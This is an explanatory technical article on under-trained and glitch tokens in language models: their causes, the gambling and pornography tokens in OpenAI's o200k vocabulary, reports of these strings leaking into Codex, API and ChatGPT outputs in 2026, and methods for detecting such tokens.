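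Developers apply weight decay differently. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it affects only the weights in use at a given step, so the embeddings of absent tokens are short but not near zero. The first OLMo model used no decay, and OLMo 2 exempts the embeddings. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 open model repositories for near-zero embeddings of tokens that the tokenizer can produce. They found such embeddings in 67 of the 190 repositories with separate embedding tables. Many of these tokens are ordinary word pieces, such as Telugu ones in a Nemotron model and Mongolian ones in Falcon-H1.

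A token that occurs only once in the training data is trained little more than one that never occurs. *TIDE* (2026) compares a token that occurs once in about 120 million tokens with one that occurs a million times. It estimates that the rare token's embedding accumulates at most a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal, assuming that squared gradients differ by no more than a factor of ten. The gap is smaller when measured in training steps. With batches of 16,384 tokens, the rare token appears in one of roughly 7,000 steps and the common one in nearly all of them.

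Further training on text that contains the missing token does not always repair it. The problem affects models that carry information through a text using gates, which multiply stored information by a factor computed from the current token. In such a model, a near-zero embedding can produce a gradient above 1.84 × 10¹⁹, whose square is too large for the usual 32-bit number format and is recorded as infinity. Standard training code then scales all gradients down by dividing them by their total size, which is now infinite, so every gradient becomes zero. When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, the model learned nothing from the current batch in about 20% of the steps, and the embeddings that caused the problem did not change.

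### When one table does both jobs

None of the 101 repositories with tied embeddings in Liu and colleagues' survey contained near-zero rows for tokens that the tokenizer can produce. In these models, training still updates an absent token's row at every step through the output layer, so the row neither stays at its initial value nor shrinks to zero. If the token later appears in a prompt, the model receives a vector that was trained only to give the token a low score.

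When a model shares one table between input and output, the output side has more influence on the table, even for ordinary tokens. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared a version of OLMo-1B that has a shared table with one that has separate tables. They aligned the tables and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The shared table had a similarity of 0.72 to the separate output table, but only 0.53 to the separate embedding table. The two versions learned from somewhat different text, but a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, which both learned from the Pile, gave a similar result (0.64 and 0.51). Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to much larger gradients from the output side early in training.

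Sharing a table also affects tokens near the centroid. If a token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, with positive weights that add up to one, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, so at temperature 0 the program will never pick that token, whatever the prompt. In a shared table, a central embedding is also a central output vector, so some of the odd tokens in the smallest GPT-2 model may be in this position. The model copied 18 of the 85 correctly, so those 18 cannot be.

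### Tokens that matching the texts would not fix

Some tokens stay untrained even if developers train the tokenizer and the model on the same text. Land and Bartolo found that many models have leftover fragments of longer tokens, like "ug" in the toy corpus. Llama 2 has " gepublic", a piece of the Dutch word " gepubliceerd" ("published"). GPT-2 has " practition". Because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens, " practition" occurs in only 13 of the 20,610 files of OpenWebText, mostly in misspellings.

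Choosing the tokenizer's text more carefully could still reduce the number of fragments. Variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens that Chizhov and colleagues examined in StarCoder2. They attribute such tokens to large code repositories that repeat the same names, and note that many fragments are pieces of these names. The last merges seem to be the weakest part of a vocabulary. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the rest with ordinary BPE tokens and the other with multi-word phrases. The second had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. This comparison did not cover how the models behaved.

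Other tokens are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from any text. Land and Bartolo identify them by converting each token to text, tokenizing that text, and checking whether the same ID comes back. The usual cause is a conflict between settings. For example, StableLM2's developers reused OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, including its multi-digit number tokens, but added a rule that splits every number into single digits. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models includes more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never uses. Unreachable tokens waste space but can't disrupt an ordinary prompt.

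Many more untrained tokens come from the way computers store characters. UTF-8, the most common system, uses one byte for an English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. It never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values, so a token for one of those bytes never appears in valid text. BPE can also merge bytes across the boundary between two characters or stop partway through one, which leaves tokens that contain only part of a character.

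Developers leave some special tokens untrained on purpose, so that they can give them a function later. Jamba v0.1, a model from AI21, has 1,542 of these. Jamba's start-of-text marker clearly occurred in training, but the model never gives it a probability above about 10⁻⁸, presumably because the marker always comes first and is never the right continuation. However, some special tokens that should be untrained show signs of training, probably because programming guides about language models mention them in plain text.

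A mismatch can also come from software that processes the same text in two different ways. The tab and carriage-return characters appear untrained in GPT-2, which suggests that a cleaning step changed or removed them before training. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Land and Bartolo suspect that these come from mishandled line breaks in the text used to train the tokenizer, since code represents a new line as a backslash followed by "n".

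### Improbable pairs of incomplete tokens

Tokens that contain part of a character can fail even when well trained. The Hindi letter "ट" takes three bytes. When the Chinese character "能" follows it, Qwen2.5's tokenizer puts the first two bytes of "ट" in one token and the third byte together with "能" in the next. Each token occurs in other text, helping to form other characters, but the two hardly ever occur side by side. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) call such a combination an improbable bigram in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*.

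To rule out under-training as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's measures and used only the better-trained half. They built up to 100 token pairs for each model and counted a phrase as a failure only if the model could not repeat it in any of four prompts. For comparison, they made pairs of complete tokens with slightly lower ranks. They then split the original phrases at character boundaries and tested them again.

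| Model | Incomplete pairs that failed | Complete pairs that failed | Same phrases split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The re-split phrases should be harder for the models because they contain more tokens and because the tokenizer never produces those sequences, so they did not appear in training. Four of the five models nevertheless failed less often on them, which suggests that the incomplete tokens, rather than the strangeness of the phrases, cause the failures. Command-R did slightly worse, and Jang and colleagues could not determine why. Counting how often each token occurs in training would miss all of these failures, because they arise from the combination of tokens.

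### Why the answer is fluent and wrong

Most programs report an error when they look up a missing entry. A language model reports no error for a token it was never trained on, because no step in the calculation checks whether the input appeared in training. Every token has an entry, the layers can process any list of numbers of the right length, and the softmax always yields a most likely token.

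Most language models are Transformers, in which each position draws information from earlier positions through attention. Liu and colleagues explain that attention brings a near-zero embedding back to normal size within one layer. The position then contains information about the surrounding text and almost none about the token itself. The model can still recognise a request to repeat something and produce an answer of the right form, but with the wrong word. DeepSeek-V3's answers about "John Nameeee" fit this description because they concerned real people called John.

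An embedding that has kept its random starting value may happen to resemble a meaningful one. *Mapping the semantic void* reports that GPT-J, when prompted, produced definitions for vectors that match no token. The definitions depended on the vector's distance from the centroid of the token embeddings and kept returning to a few seemingly arbitrary subjects, including holes and small, flat, yellowish-white things. A vector can therefore have a stable meaning for a model even if it never appeared in training. Nobody has used this to explain why " SolidGoldMagikarp" in particular became "distribute".

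### Where frequency and behaviour disagree

The gradient and decay formulas describe what happens to a token's vectors. The link between an untrained vector and a wrong answer is based on observation, and that evidence is less clear. The best support comes from OLMo v1.7, whose training text is public. Land and Bartolo's measures of the vectors correlate with how often a token occurred in that text, over ten orders of magnitude, and also predict well which tokens the model cannot produce.

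Lack of training cannot explain every glitch token. In Lao Mein's counts from OpenWebText, most of the known GPT-2 glitch tokens are rare, and "EStreamFrame" and "?????-?????-" do not occur at all. But ".[", another known glitch token, occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly where a reference number follows the end of a Wikipedia sentence.

Lao Mein proposes that models learn to ignore tokens that don't help predict what comes next, such as a reference mark in the middle of an article or a Japanese word beside its English translation. When a user asks what such a token means, the answer depends on a position that the model has learned to skip. This hypothesis covers both common and rare tokens, but Lao Mein inferred it from the contexts in which the tokens occur and had not yet examined the model's internal calculations. A simpler possibility is that a count in OpenWebText is a poor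 guide to how often the tested models encountered ".[", because the list of glitch tokens came from tests on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which learned from different text than GPT-2.

Rare tokens don't always malfunction either. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens* reports that some fragments start to malfunction when their count falls below about 15. Among the examples it lists, " practition" and "ortunately" malfunction, but the others mostly don't.

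Models that share a vocabulary can also differ widely in how many under-trained tokens they have. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B, and 306 in Command R and 75 in Command R+. The larger model had fewer in both pairs, possibly because it made better use of a few examples. But of the two GPT-2 models they tested, the larger had more, with 67 compared to 49 in the smaller.

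The positions that Rumbelow and Watkins measured are only partly explained. GPT-J has separate input and output embedding tables, so weight decay should bring the embeddings of absent tokens close to zero. The average of many vectors that point in different directions also lies near zero, which would put these tokens near the centroid, as observed. However, decay should also have made their embeddings the shortest of all, and they were not. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models both use a shared table, yet the odd tokens are close to the centroid in one and far from it in the other. The formula predicts that absent tokens move in a common direction, but not how far they end up from the other tokens.

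## Gambling and pornography strings in OpenAI's vocabulary

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it replaced the cl100k vocabulary with o200k, which is twice as large, at about 200,000 tokens. Many of the additions are Chinese words and phrases that cl100k had split into smaller pieces. Chinese speakers who read the list found that a large share of the longest Chinese tokens were advertisements for gambling and pornography websites. One of them, 天天中彩票, means "win the lottery every day".

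Chinese writers put no spaces between words, so a whole slogan, like a username, can become a single token if it occurs often enough. People seldom repeat a phrase of six or seven characters exactly, but advertisers paste the same phrase into thousands of pages. The share of advertisements therefore rises with token length, from 68% of o200k's four-character tokens to 98% of those with six or more characters, according to *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

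### A count of polluted tokens

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the Chinese tokens systematically in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They define a polluted Chinese token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. For example, pornography and gambling are undesirable, "big banana" is uncommon, and "leave something for the master", which reads like a guestbook prompt, is useless.

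Such tokens often have a hidden meaning. For example, 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. Zhang and colleagues therefore had six experts and six students look up doubtful tokens on Google. They classified a token as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results fell into that category.

The team focused on long tokens, those with more than two Chinese characters. GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 1,660 of these, and the team labelled 773 of them polluted. Gambling accounts for 459 and adult content for 219, together 41% of all long tokens. The remaining polluted tokens are phrases from video sites, odd fragments and advertisements for unofficial game servers.

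Labelling the far larger Chinese vocabularies of other models by hand would have taken too long, so Zhang and colleagues trained a Chinese model, GLM-4-32B, on their experts' labels and gave it the first ten Google results for each token. They applied this detector, POCDETECT, to the other vocabularies in a comparison of 23 models.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
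|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1, 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo | 0 | 0% |

The percentages for Llama 3 and MiniCPM look high only because each vocabulary has about 100 long Chinese tokens. The detector also seems to flag more tokens than the definition covers. Its hits for DeepSeek include phrases meaning "sexual disease" and "play a game", and its only hit for Gemma means "of game". The real gap between OpenAI's vocabulary and the others is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

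Zhang and colleagues then asked OpenAI's models to explain each token and to repeat it. They used DeepSeek-V3 to grade the explanations, and counted a repetition as correct only if it matched the token exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the ten models.

| Model | Normal tokens explained | Polluted tokens explained | Normal tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
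|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo still uses cl100k, which splits the slogans into several familiar tokens, and it repeated every slogan. It had some difficulty explaining them, so the other models' trouble with meaning is partly due to how obscure the phrases are. But that can't explain why GPT-4o fails to repeat nearly half of them.

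### Estimating spam from token IDs

BPE numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and it merges frequent strings first. A token's ID therefore gives a rough idea of how often the string occurred in the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues modelled the relationship with a formula based on Zipf's law, according to which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

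F(i) = a · iᵇ

Here F(i) is the frequency of the token with ID *i*, and *b* is negative. The formula plots as a straight line on logarithmic scales. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on four open text collections, counted every token, and fitted one line through the middle of the points and two more near their upper and lower edges. These lines give a median estimate and a range for a token's frequency based on its ID.

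The method's accuracy varies between collections. For most pairs of collections, the range fitted on one contained the true frequency of at least 96% of the polluted tokens in the other. For Dolma, ranges fitted on the other three collections contained only 60% to 69%. In a further test on mC4, a large multilingual web collection, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a direct count gave 2.14%.

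Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-4o, using token 185,946, which spells the Chinese name of a Japanese pornographic actress. Three shorter pieces of the name are also tokens and occur in nothing else. Under the formula, the name makes up an estimated 0.000085% of the Chinese text. Since it makes up about 0.017% of the text on pages that mention it, such pages would account for about 0.5% of the Chinese text. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name received the ID 181,497, close to the real one. Higher and lower rates gave clearly different IDs.

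Zhang and colleagues also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite form of "hello". This figure is misleading because their formula for shares of text multiplies each token's frequency by its length in bytes. The name has five characters and 您好 has two, which alone gives a factor of 2.5. The two token IDs differ by only 1.4%, so the method implies that the two strings occurred almost equally often.

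The 0.5% estimate also has a more basic limit, because a token's ID reflects the text used to build the tokenizer. Zhang and colleagues present the estimate as a share of GPT-4o's training data, but OpenAI may have removed much of this material before training the model. They note that they cannot check the figure against OpenAI's data.

### The embeddings of gpt-oss

OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss also let outsiders investigate the vocabulary through the models' embeddings, which anyone can download. The models use o200k with some extra special tokens. In September 2025 one researcher calculated the length, or norm, of every embedding. About 936 form a separate group with lengths around 2. These belong almost entirely to reserved special tokens and to single bytes, many of which never occur in valid text. These tokens probably never appeared in training, so weight decay shrank their embeddings.

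The gambling and pornography tokens are not in this group. Many of them have some of the longest embeddings in the table.

| Token | Meaning | Length of embedding |
|---|---|---|
| " accordingly" | | 246.7 |
| " code" | | 243.7 |
| "The" | | 233.2 |
| 这里只有精品 | "only fine things here" | 212.4 |
| 彩娱乐彩票 | a lottery advertisement | 207.7 |
| 北京赛车怎么 | "how to [play] Beijing Racing" | 201.2 |
| 大香蕉网 | an adult website | 199.8 |
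| Typical unused token | | about 2 |

This is puzzling because a token that never occurs should end up among the 936. It also differs from what Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-J, where the odd tokens were close to the centroid. In gpt-oss the long embeddings are far from the centroid and tend to point in more similar directions than random embeddings do.

The lengths are good evidence that these tokens occurred in training. Because gpt-oss has separate embedding and output tables, the embedding of a token that never appears in training can only shrink. If all the embeddings started at similar lengths, one that is now 100 times as long as an unused token's must have changed because the model read the token. The argument would fail if OpenAI had copied the starting values from an older model. We also can't tell from the lengths how often the token occurred, or why a few appearances would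 make its embedding so long. A commenter on the analysis warned that many factors affect an embedding's length.

The researcher also tested two gpt-oss models and three versions of GPT-5 on 50 Chinese tokens with very long embeddings. Each model had four attempts to translate each token into English and name its language. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. The published results list 49 strings. GPT-5 was right all four times for 18 of them and wrong all four times for 19, while GPT-5 mini was right every time for only 4. All five OpenAI models failed every attempt on 11 strings.

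One of the strings that GPT-5 partly understood means "watch explicit videos for free". GPT-5 recognised it as Chinese, connected it with watching something and listed some of its characters. A model couldn't do this if training had never changed the numbers that represent the string, so the researcher concluded that the string had been in GPT-5's training text.

The researcher also concluded that the strings the models failed to recognise were probably absent from the training text. That conflicts with the embeddings, which were long for every string in the test. A string can appear in the training text often enough to change its embedding without the model learning to translate it, especially if it appears in a list of similar strings with no explanation.

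The strings that the models recognised tend to have more search hits on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. Some GitHub projects are spam, and others contain lists of words for content filters to block. The researcher compared the number of hits with the number of correct answers and found a Spearman correlation of 0.448, on a measure where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. This suggests that GitHub is one source of the strings, but a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

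### Filtered out or trained on?

爱范儿's explanation for these tokens is that OpenAI removed the advertisements after it built the tokenizer but before it trained the model. Rumbelow and Watkins proposed the same kind of explanation for " SolidGoldMagikarp". One commentator argued in 2024 that if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on so much Chinese spam, people should have seen the model recite more of it.

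Zhang and colleagues suppose instead that the spam was in the pretraining text but absent from later training. They found a news page in mC4 that has a normal article in the middle, advertisements at the top and bottom, and 67 occurrences of one gambling token from GPT-4o's vocabulary. A filter that judges whole pages might well keep such a page. The slogans on pages like this appear next to one another, which would explain why GPT-4o often responds to one polluted token with others.

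Both accounts can be partly true. A filter could remove dedicated gambling sites and still miss advertisements around news articles, spam on GitHub and lists of blocked words. gpt-oss's embeddings rule out the strict version of the filtering account for that model, at least for the tokens with long embeddings, but they don't support the view that OpenAI trained on all the spam its tokenizer was built from.

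The model may also have trained on these tokens enough to learn their rough meanings but not the exact strings. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is also a glitch token, it answered with the Malayalam word for "people".

### Gambling strings in Codex and the API

Until 2026, the known problems arose when somebody put one of these tokens in a prompt. Early that year, OpenAI's models started to produce the strings on their own. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted one of the first public reports in late January, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had written gambling slogans into its messages and a code file. The slogans seemed to appear when it used a file-editing tool.

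To use a tool, models such as GPT-5 write a short text containing the tool's name and instructions, and the surrounding software carries out those instructions. In the output that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted, the editing tool's name appears repeatedly, each time followed by a lottery slogan, the name of a video site or a fragment of Thai, Hindi or Gujarati, and usually by "json", the name of a data format.

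Another developer in the thread posted a GPT-5.3-Codex log dated 20 February. The model had described a test plan in Japanese and asked whether the user agreed. The message should have ended there, but it continued with a row of plus and hash signs, the word "assistant", the name of a tool, an Armenian word, a lottery slogan, "json" and a command to look up the date. All this appeared in the answer, and then the task ended.

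This developer saw the strings only in long sessions and got none from Codex 5.2 on the same task. But the last request in the logged session contained only about 38,000 tokens, or 15% of what the model could handle.

The same problem occurred in the API, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. 爱范儿 dates these cases to February, but one developer reported an example from 23 January. GPT-5.2 was running a telephone assistant and had to answer only with commands in a fixed format. It wrote a correct command and then added two unrelated Chinese characters. Other commands ended with the name of a gambling platform, the Thai word for "thirty-one" or fragments of Georgian and Armenian. The developer had never seen this with GPT-4.1.

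In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, another developer described a GPT-5.2 model that wrote Chinese gambling slogans instead of using a tool. It then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. The developer's instructions contained no Chinese, and web search was off, so the text can't have come from a web page. ChatGPT could not translate the Chinese when the developer showed it the output, but Google's Gemini could. Later, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reported similar strings from GPT-5.4 in a service that handled customers' insurance details.

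By April the problem was so familiar that Chinese developers joked about it. A member of the forum LINUX DO worried that a company reselling access to GPT had been hacked, because its answers contained lottery advertisements. Others congratulated the member, since the advertisements proved that the reseller was providing the real GPT.

### From programming tools to chat titles

OpenAI's support staff had asked for examples in the forum but, according to 爱范儿, did not acknowledge the problem until 25 July. They expected a future model update to solve it. The strings reached ordinary users in mid-August, when ChatGPT began adding them to the titles it generates for conversations. One Chinese title read "Explain Sisyphus's happiness" followed by "entertainment supervisor", a phrase from gambling advertisements.

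Such titles became less common in September, and by early October the strings had almost disappeared from answers, but they still appeared elsewhere in the product. In October, Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, described gambling characters in a ChatGPT notification and warned that the known cases do not establish a common cause or a coordinated attack. A thread on OpenAI's forum about a gambling string in a chat title was still active on 27 November.

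### A failure to stop

爱范儿's explanation for the titles is an outsider's inference. It suggests that a separate model, probably a small one, writes each title and should then produce a control token that ends the text. Sometimes the model fails to produce that token, and the program has to pick another. The spam tokens are all meaningless to the model, so it picks one of them when a meaningless token is required.

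Some titles support the first half of this account. One should have ended after "Create comic" but continued with a Kannada word for "picture" and then "Wait must Chinese 1-4 words", which looks like the model's reasoning about its instructions. An older forum thread, *ChatGPT title summary AI can't reliably extract and write titles*, shows a title containing a similar leaked instruction to use one to four words. Another title ended in the same plus and hash signs as the Codex log.

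Other reports suggest that models have trouble ending their output. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes scheduled tasks in which the model wrote a normal report, then what looked like internal data, then a gambling phrase. In *Intermittent Multiple Responses in Single Output with gpt-5.2-chat-latest*, the model failed to stop after one answer and gave two to four similar answers to the same question, but no spam.

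The second half of the account is weaker. Tokens that a model has never seen should be the least likely choice, because training lowers their scores at every step. The added words also seem too closely related to the text before them to be random picks from a set of meaningless tokens. A title about filling in one's education ended with the stem of an Armenian word for "level", and the Kannada word for "picture" came after "comic". The model must have learned something about these words to put them there.

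### Why an improbable token gets picked

Chance alone does not explain the strings. If each of the 773 polluted tokens had a probability of one in 100 million at every step, one of them would appear about once in 130,000 tokens, often enough for people to notice on a service with many millions of users. But the strings would then appear at random points, in the middle of sentences as often as at the end. The telephone assistant also ran at temperature 0, so the junk token was the most probable one at that point in the text.

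Their position gives a better clue, because they appear where control tokens belong in the message format OpenAI documents for gpt-oss. In that format, a tool call contains the word "commentary", the name of the tool, and a control token followed by "json". In the Codex log of 20 February, the Armenian word for "commentary" follows the tool's name, and the lottery slogan stands directly before "json", in place of the control token. Ryan_Rosztoczy1's output even contains the Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "-ary". The plus and hash signs stand before "assistant", where control tokens should end one message and begin the next. If GPT-5.3-Codex uses the same format, it was following the correct sequence but replacing some of the expected tokens with others.

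One possible reason is that the software running the model sometimes blocks a control token, for example because a setting forbids tool calls. If the blocked token had a probability of 99.99%, the probabilities of all the other tokens are scaled up from a total of 0.01% to 100%, so a junk token at 0.006% rises to 60%. Training that makes a junk token very improbable doesn't prevent this, because only its probability relative to the other remaining tokens matters.

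A detail in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* fits this idea. The developer had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and switched off parallel calls. After removing both settings, they could no longer reproduce the problem, though this may have been a coincidence. A block on tool calls would not explain the chat titles, which need no tools. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the idea.

Faulty software can also produce wrong tokens directly. In February 2024 ChatGPT wrote nonsense for several hours because a calculation error on some processors made it pick slightly wrong token numbers, according to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). That error garbled whole answers. The strings of 2026 follow otherwise normal text, so a similar error could explain them only if it occurred mainly where a control token is due.

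The logs contain mostly isolated slogans, mixed with Thai, Armenian and Telugu words unrelated to Chinese gambling. One forum member suspected that OpenAI had fine-tuned the models on polluted data, but that would probably have produced longer passages of advertising, including the sentences that surround such slogans on websites.

Zhang and colleagues' account may explain why one slogan is followed by others. If slogans appeared side by side in the training text, each one makes the next more likely. Two of the strings in GPT-5.2's output, 东臣 and 平台总代理 ("general agent for the platform"), were also among the tokens with long embeddings in gpt-oss. GPT-5 translated 平台总代理 correctly every time but never translated 东臣 correctly, so a model can evidently produce a token whether or not it can explain it.

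### Which models are affected

These failures depend on the vocabulary, since a model without single tokens for the slogans would have to write each one piece by piece. But the vocabulary alone is not enough to cause them, because the developer of the telephone assistant had no such trouble with GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. Something that changed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, in the models or in the software that runs them, must have contributed.

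It is unclear whether the problem is limited to OpenAI. 爱范儿 reports that models with clean vocabularies have never had it. A reply in the thread about Codex's scheduled tasks mentions similar noise from Gemini and other models, but neither source gives examples.

GPT-5 and gpt-oss use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues noted in August 2025, and the strings from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggest that those models do too. The evidence for GPT-6 is inconclusive. Gambling strings still appeared in ChatGPT after GPT-6 was released, but they may come from an older model that writes the titles. 爱范儿 considers a new vocabulary unlikely in the near future, because OpenAI would have to retrain its models to use it.

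## How glitch tokens are detected

The most direct way to find glitch tokens is to ask a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary and compare each answer with the original. This is simple but slow, because a model writes about twenty tokens in reply to each request, according to *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). In that study, testing all 256,000 tokens of Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, took 3,575 minutes, or about two and a half days, on a machine with two A100 processors. A larger model needs more computing for every answer. The search also has to start again for each new model, because two models with the same vocabulary can fail on different tokens.

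Some researchers test every token anyway. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on every token in ten models, some with vocabularies of 262,144 tokens, before trying out a repair method. Most other methods first predict which tokens are likely to fail and then test only those.

### Measuring the vectors

Land and Bartolo make this prediction from the model's tables, without running the model. If a model has separate tables, they calculate the length of each token's embedding:

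‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + eᵢ₃² + …)

Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of absent tokens, so the shortest embeddings are the most suspicious. In a model with tied embeddings this does not happen, and Land and Bartolo use the shared direction in which training pushes the output vectors of absent tokens. They choose *m* tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as reserved placeholders, and average their output vectors to get a reference vector *r*:

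r = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m

They then calculate the cosine distance between *r* and the output vector of every token in the vocabulary:

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

The distance ranges from 0 for a vector that points the same way as *r* to 2 for one that points the opposite way, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

Either measure ranks the tokens but gives no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and test those tokens with three prompts that make repetition as easy as possible. The first is a record of a device that repeats its input exactly, with about twenty examples of the token being copied. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the phrase. The third is a line of text that keeps repeating the token.

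The model generates three tokens after each prompt. Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% at all three positions in every prompt.

### A worked example

The username "xqz" entered the toy vocabulary from a single page. Suppose a model with tied embeddings uses this vocabulary, but its training data did not include that page. Each of its vectors has only two numbers, and all the figures here are invented.

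Two placeholder tokens have the vectors (−0.9, 0.1) and (−1.1, −0.1), so the reference vector is their average, (−1, 0). The vector of "xqz" is (−0.8, 0.2). Its dot product with the reference vector is 0.8, and their lengths are 0.825 and 1, so the cosine distance is 1 − 0.8/0.825, or about 0.03. The same calculation for three other tokens gives this ranking.

| Token | Vector | Distance from reference | Highest probability in the prompts | Result |
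|---|---|---|---|---|
| xqz | (−0.8, 0.2) | 0.03 | 0.6% | Confirmed |
| ug | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 41% | Not confirmed |
| pun | (0, 1) | 1.00 | | Not tested |
| hug | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.60 | | Not tested |

Four tokens are too few for a 2% cut-off, so suppose that the top two go on to the prompts. The model gives "xqz" probabilities of 0.2%, 0.04% and 0.6%. All three are below 1%, which confirms the token. It gives "ug" 0.3%, 2% and 41%. The vector for "ug" looks suspicious because the token is a leftover fragment, but the model can produce it when the prompt makes the answer obvious.

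### How much the vectors miss

To check the 2% cut-off, Land and Bartolo ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens of OLMo v1.7, nearly its whole vocabulary, and 191 failed. The 993 tokens with the shortest embeddings included 175 of them, so prompting only that 2% would have found 92% of the failures. Indicators that use the output vectors found 177 to 179. Land and Bartolo also tried measuring distances after removing the component that all the vectors share, but this did not consistently improve the results.

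In the 24 models tested, the confirmed tokens usually make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The cut-off limits this share to 2%, so the figure is probably too low for some models. In Qwen1.5 32B, for example, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates failed, so many more failing tokens may lie just beyond the cut-off.

The indicators detect signs of missing training, but a token without those signs can still cause problems. For example, ranking tokens from shortest to longest embedding would put the gambling slogans in gpt-oss near the end of the list, even though the models could not translate many of them.

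The prompts can also give misleading results. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign token instead of repeating it, and a token can pass after twenty examples but still fail in an ordinary request. Land and Bartolo chose a strict threshold to find the most reliable cases, and they note that some tokens it excludes can still cause errors.

### Searching for clusters

Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in the space of embeddings. If one token fails, its neighbours are therefore worth testing. Their program, GlitchHunter, uses this in repeated rounds:

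1. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight.
2. It divides this network into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups whose members have strong links to one another.
3. It tests a random 5% of each cluster and discards the clusters in which no sampled token fails.
4. It builds a new network from the remaining tokens and starts again. When a round discards nothing, it reports all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

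The weight of a link depends on the distance *d* between the two tokens:

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ is the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The program sets σ separately for each token so that its 50 weights add up to log₂ 50, or about 5.6. This keeps tokens in sparse regions connected to their neighbours about as strongly as tokens in dense regions are.

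Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open models, including two GPT-2 models, two Llama 2 models and two versions of ChatGLM. Testing every token took 365 minutes on average, while GlitchHunter took about 83. On average, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens (precision), and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens (recall). Recall ranged from 45% for ChatGLM-6B to 80% for Vicuna-13B.

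The small samples are one likely reason for the missed tokens. If a cluster has 100 tokens and 5 of them are glitch tokens, a sample of 5 tokens contains none of them 77% of the time, and the program then discards the whole cluster. Glitch tokens that lie far from any others are even easier to miss.

One of the comparison figures casts some doubt on these results. Li and colleagues also picked half of each vocabulary at random, which should capture half of the glitch tokens, but they report an average recall of only 39%, a gap too large to be due to chance over 100 repetitions.

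### Classifying internal activity

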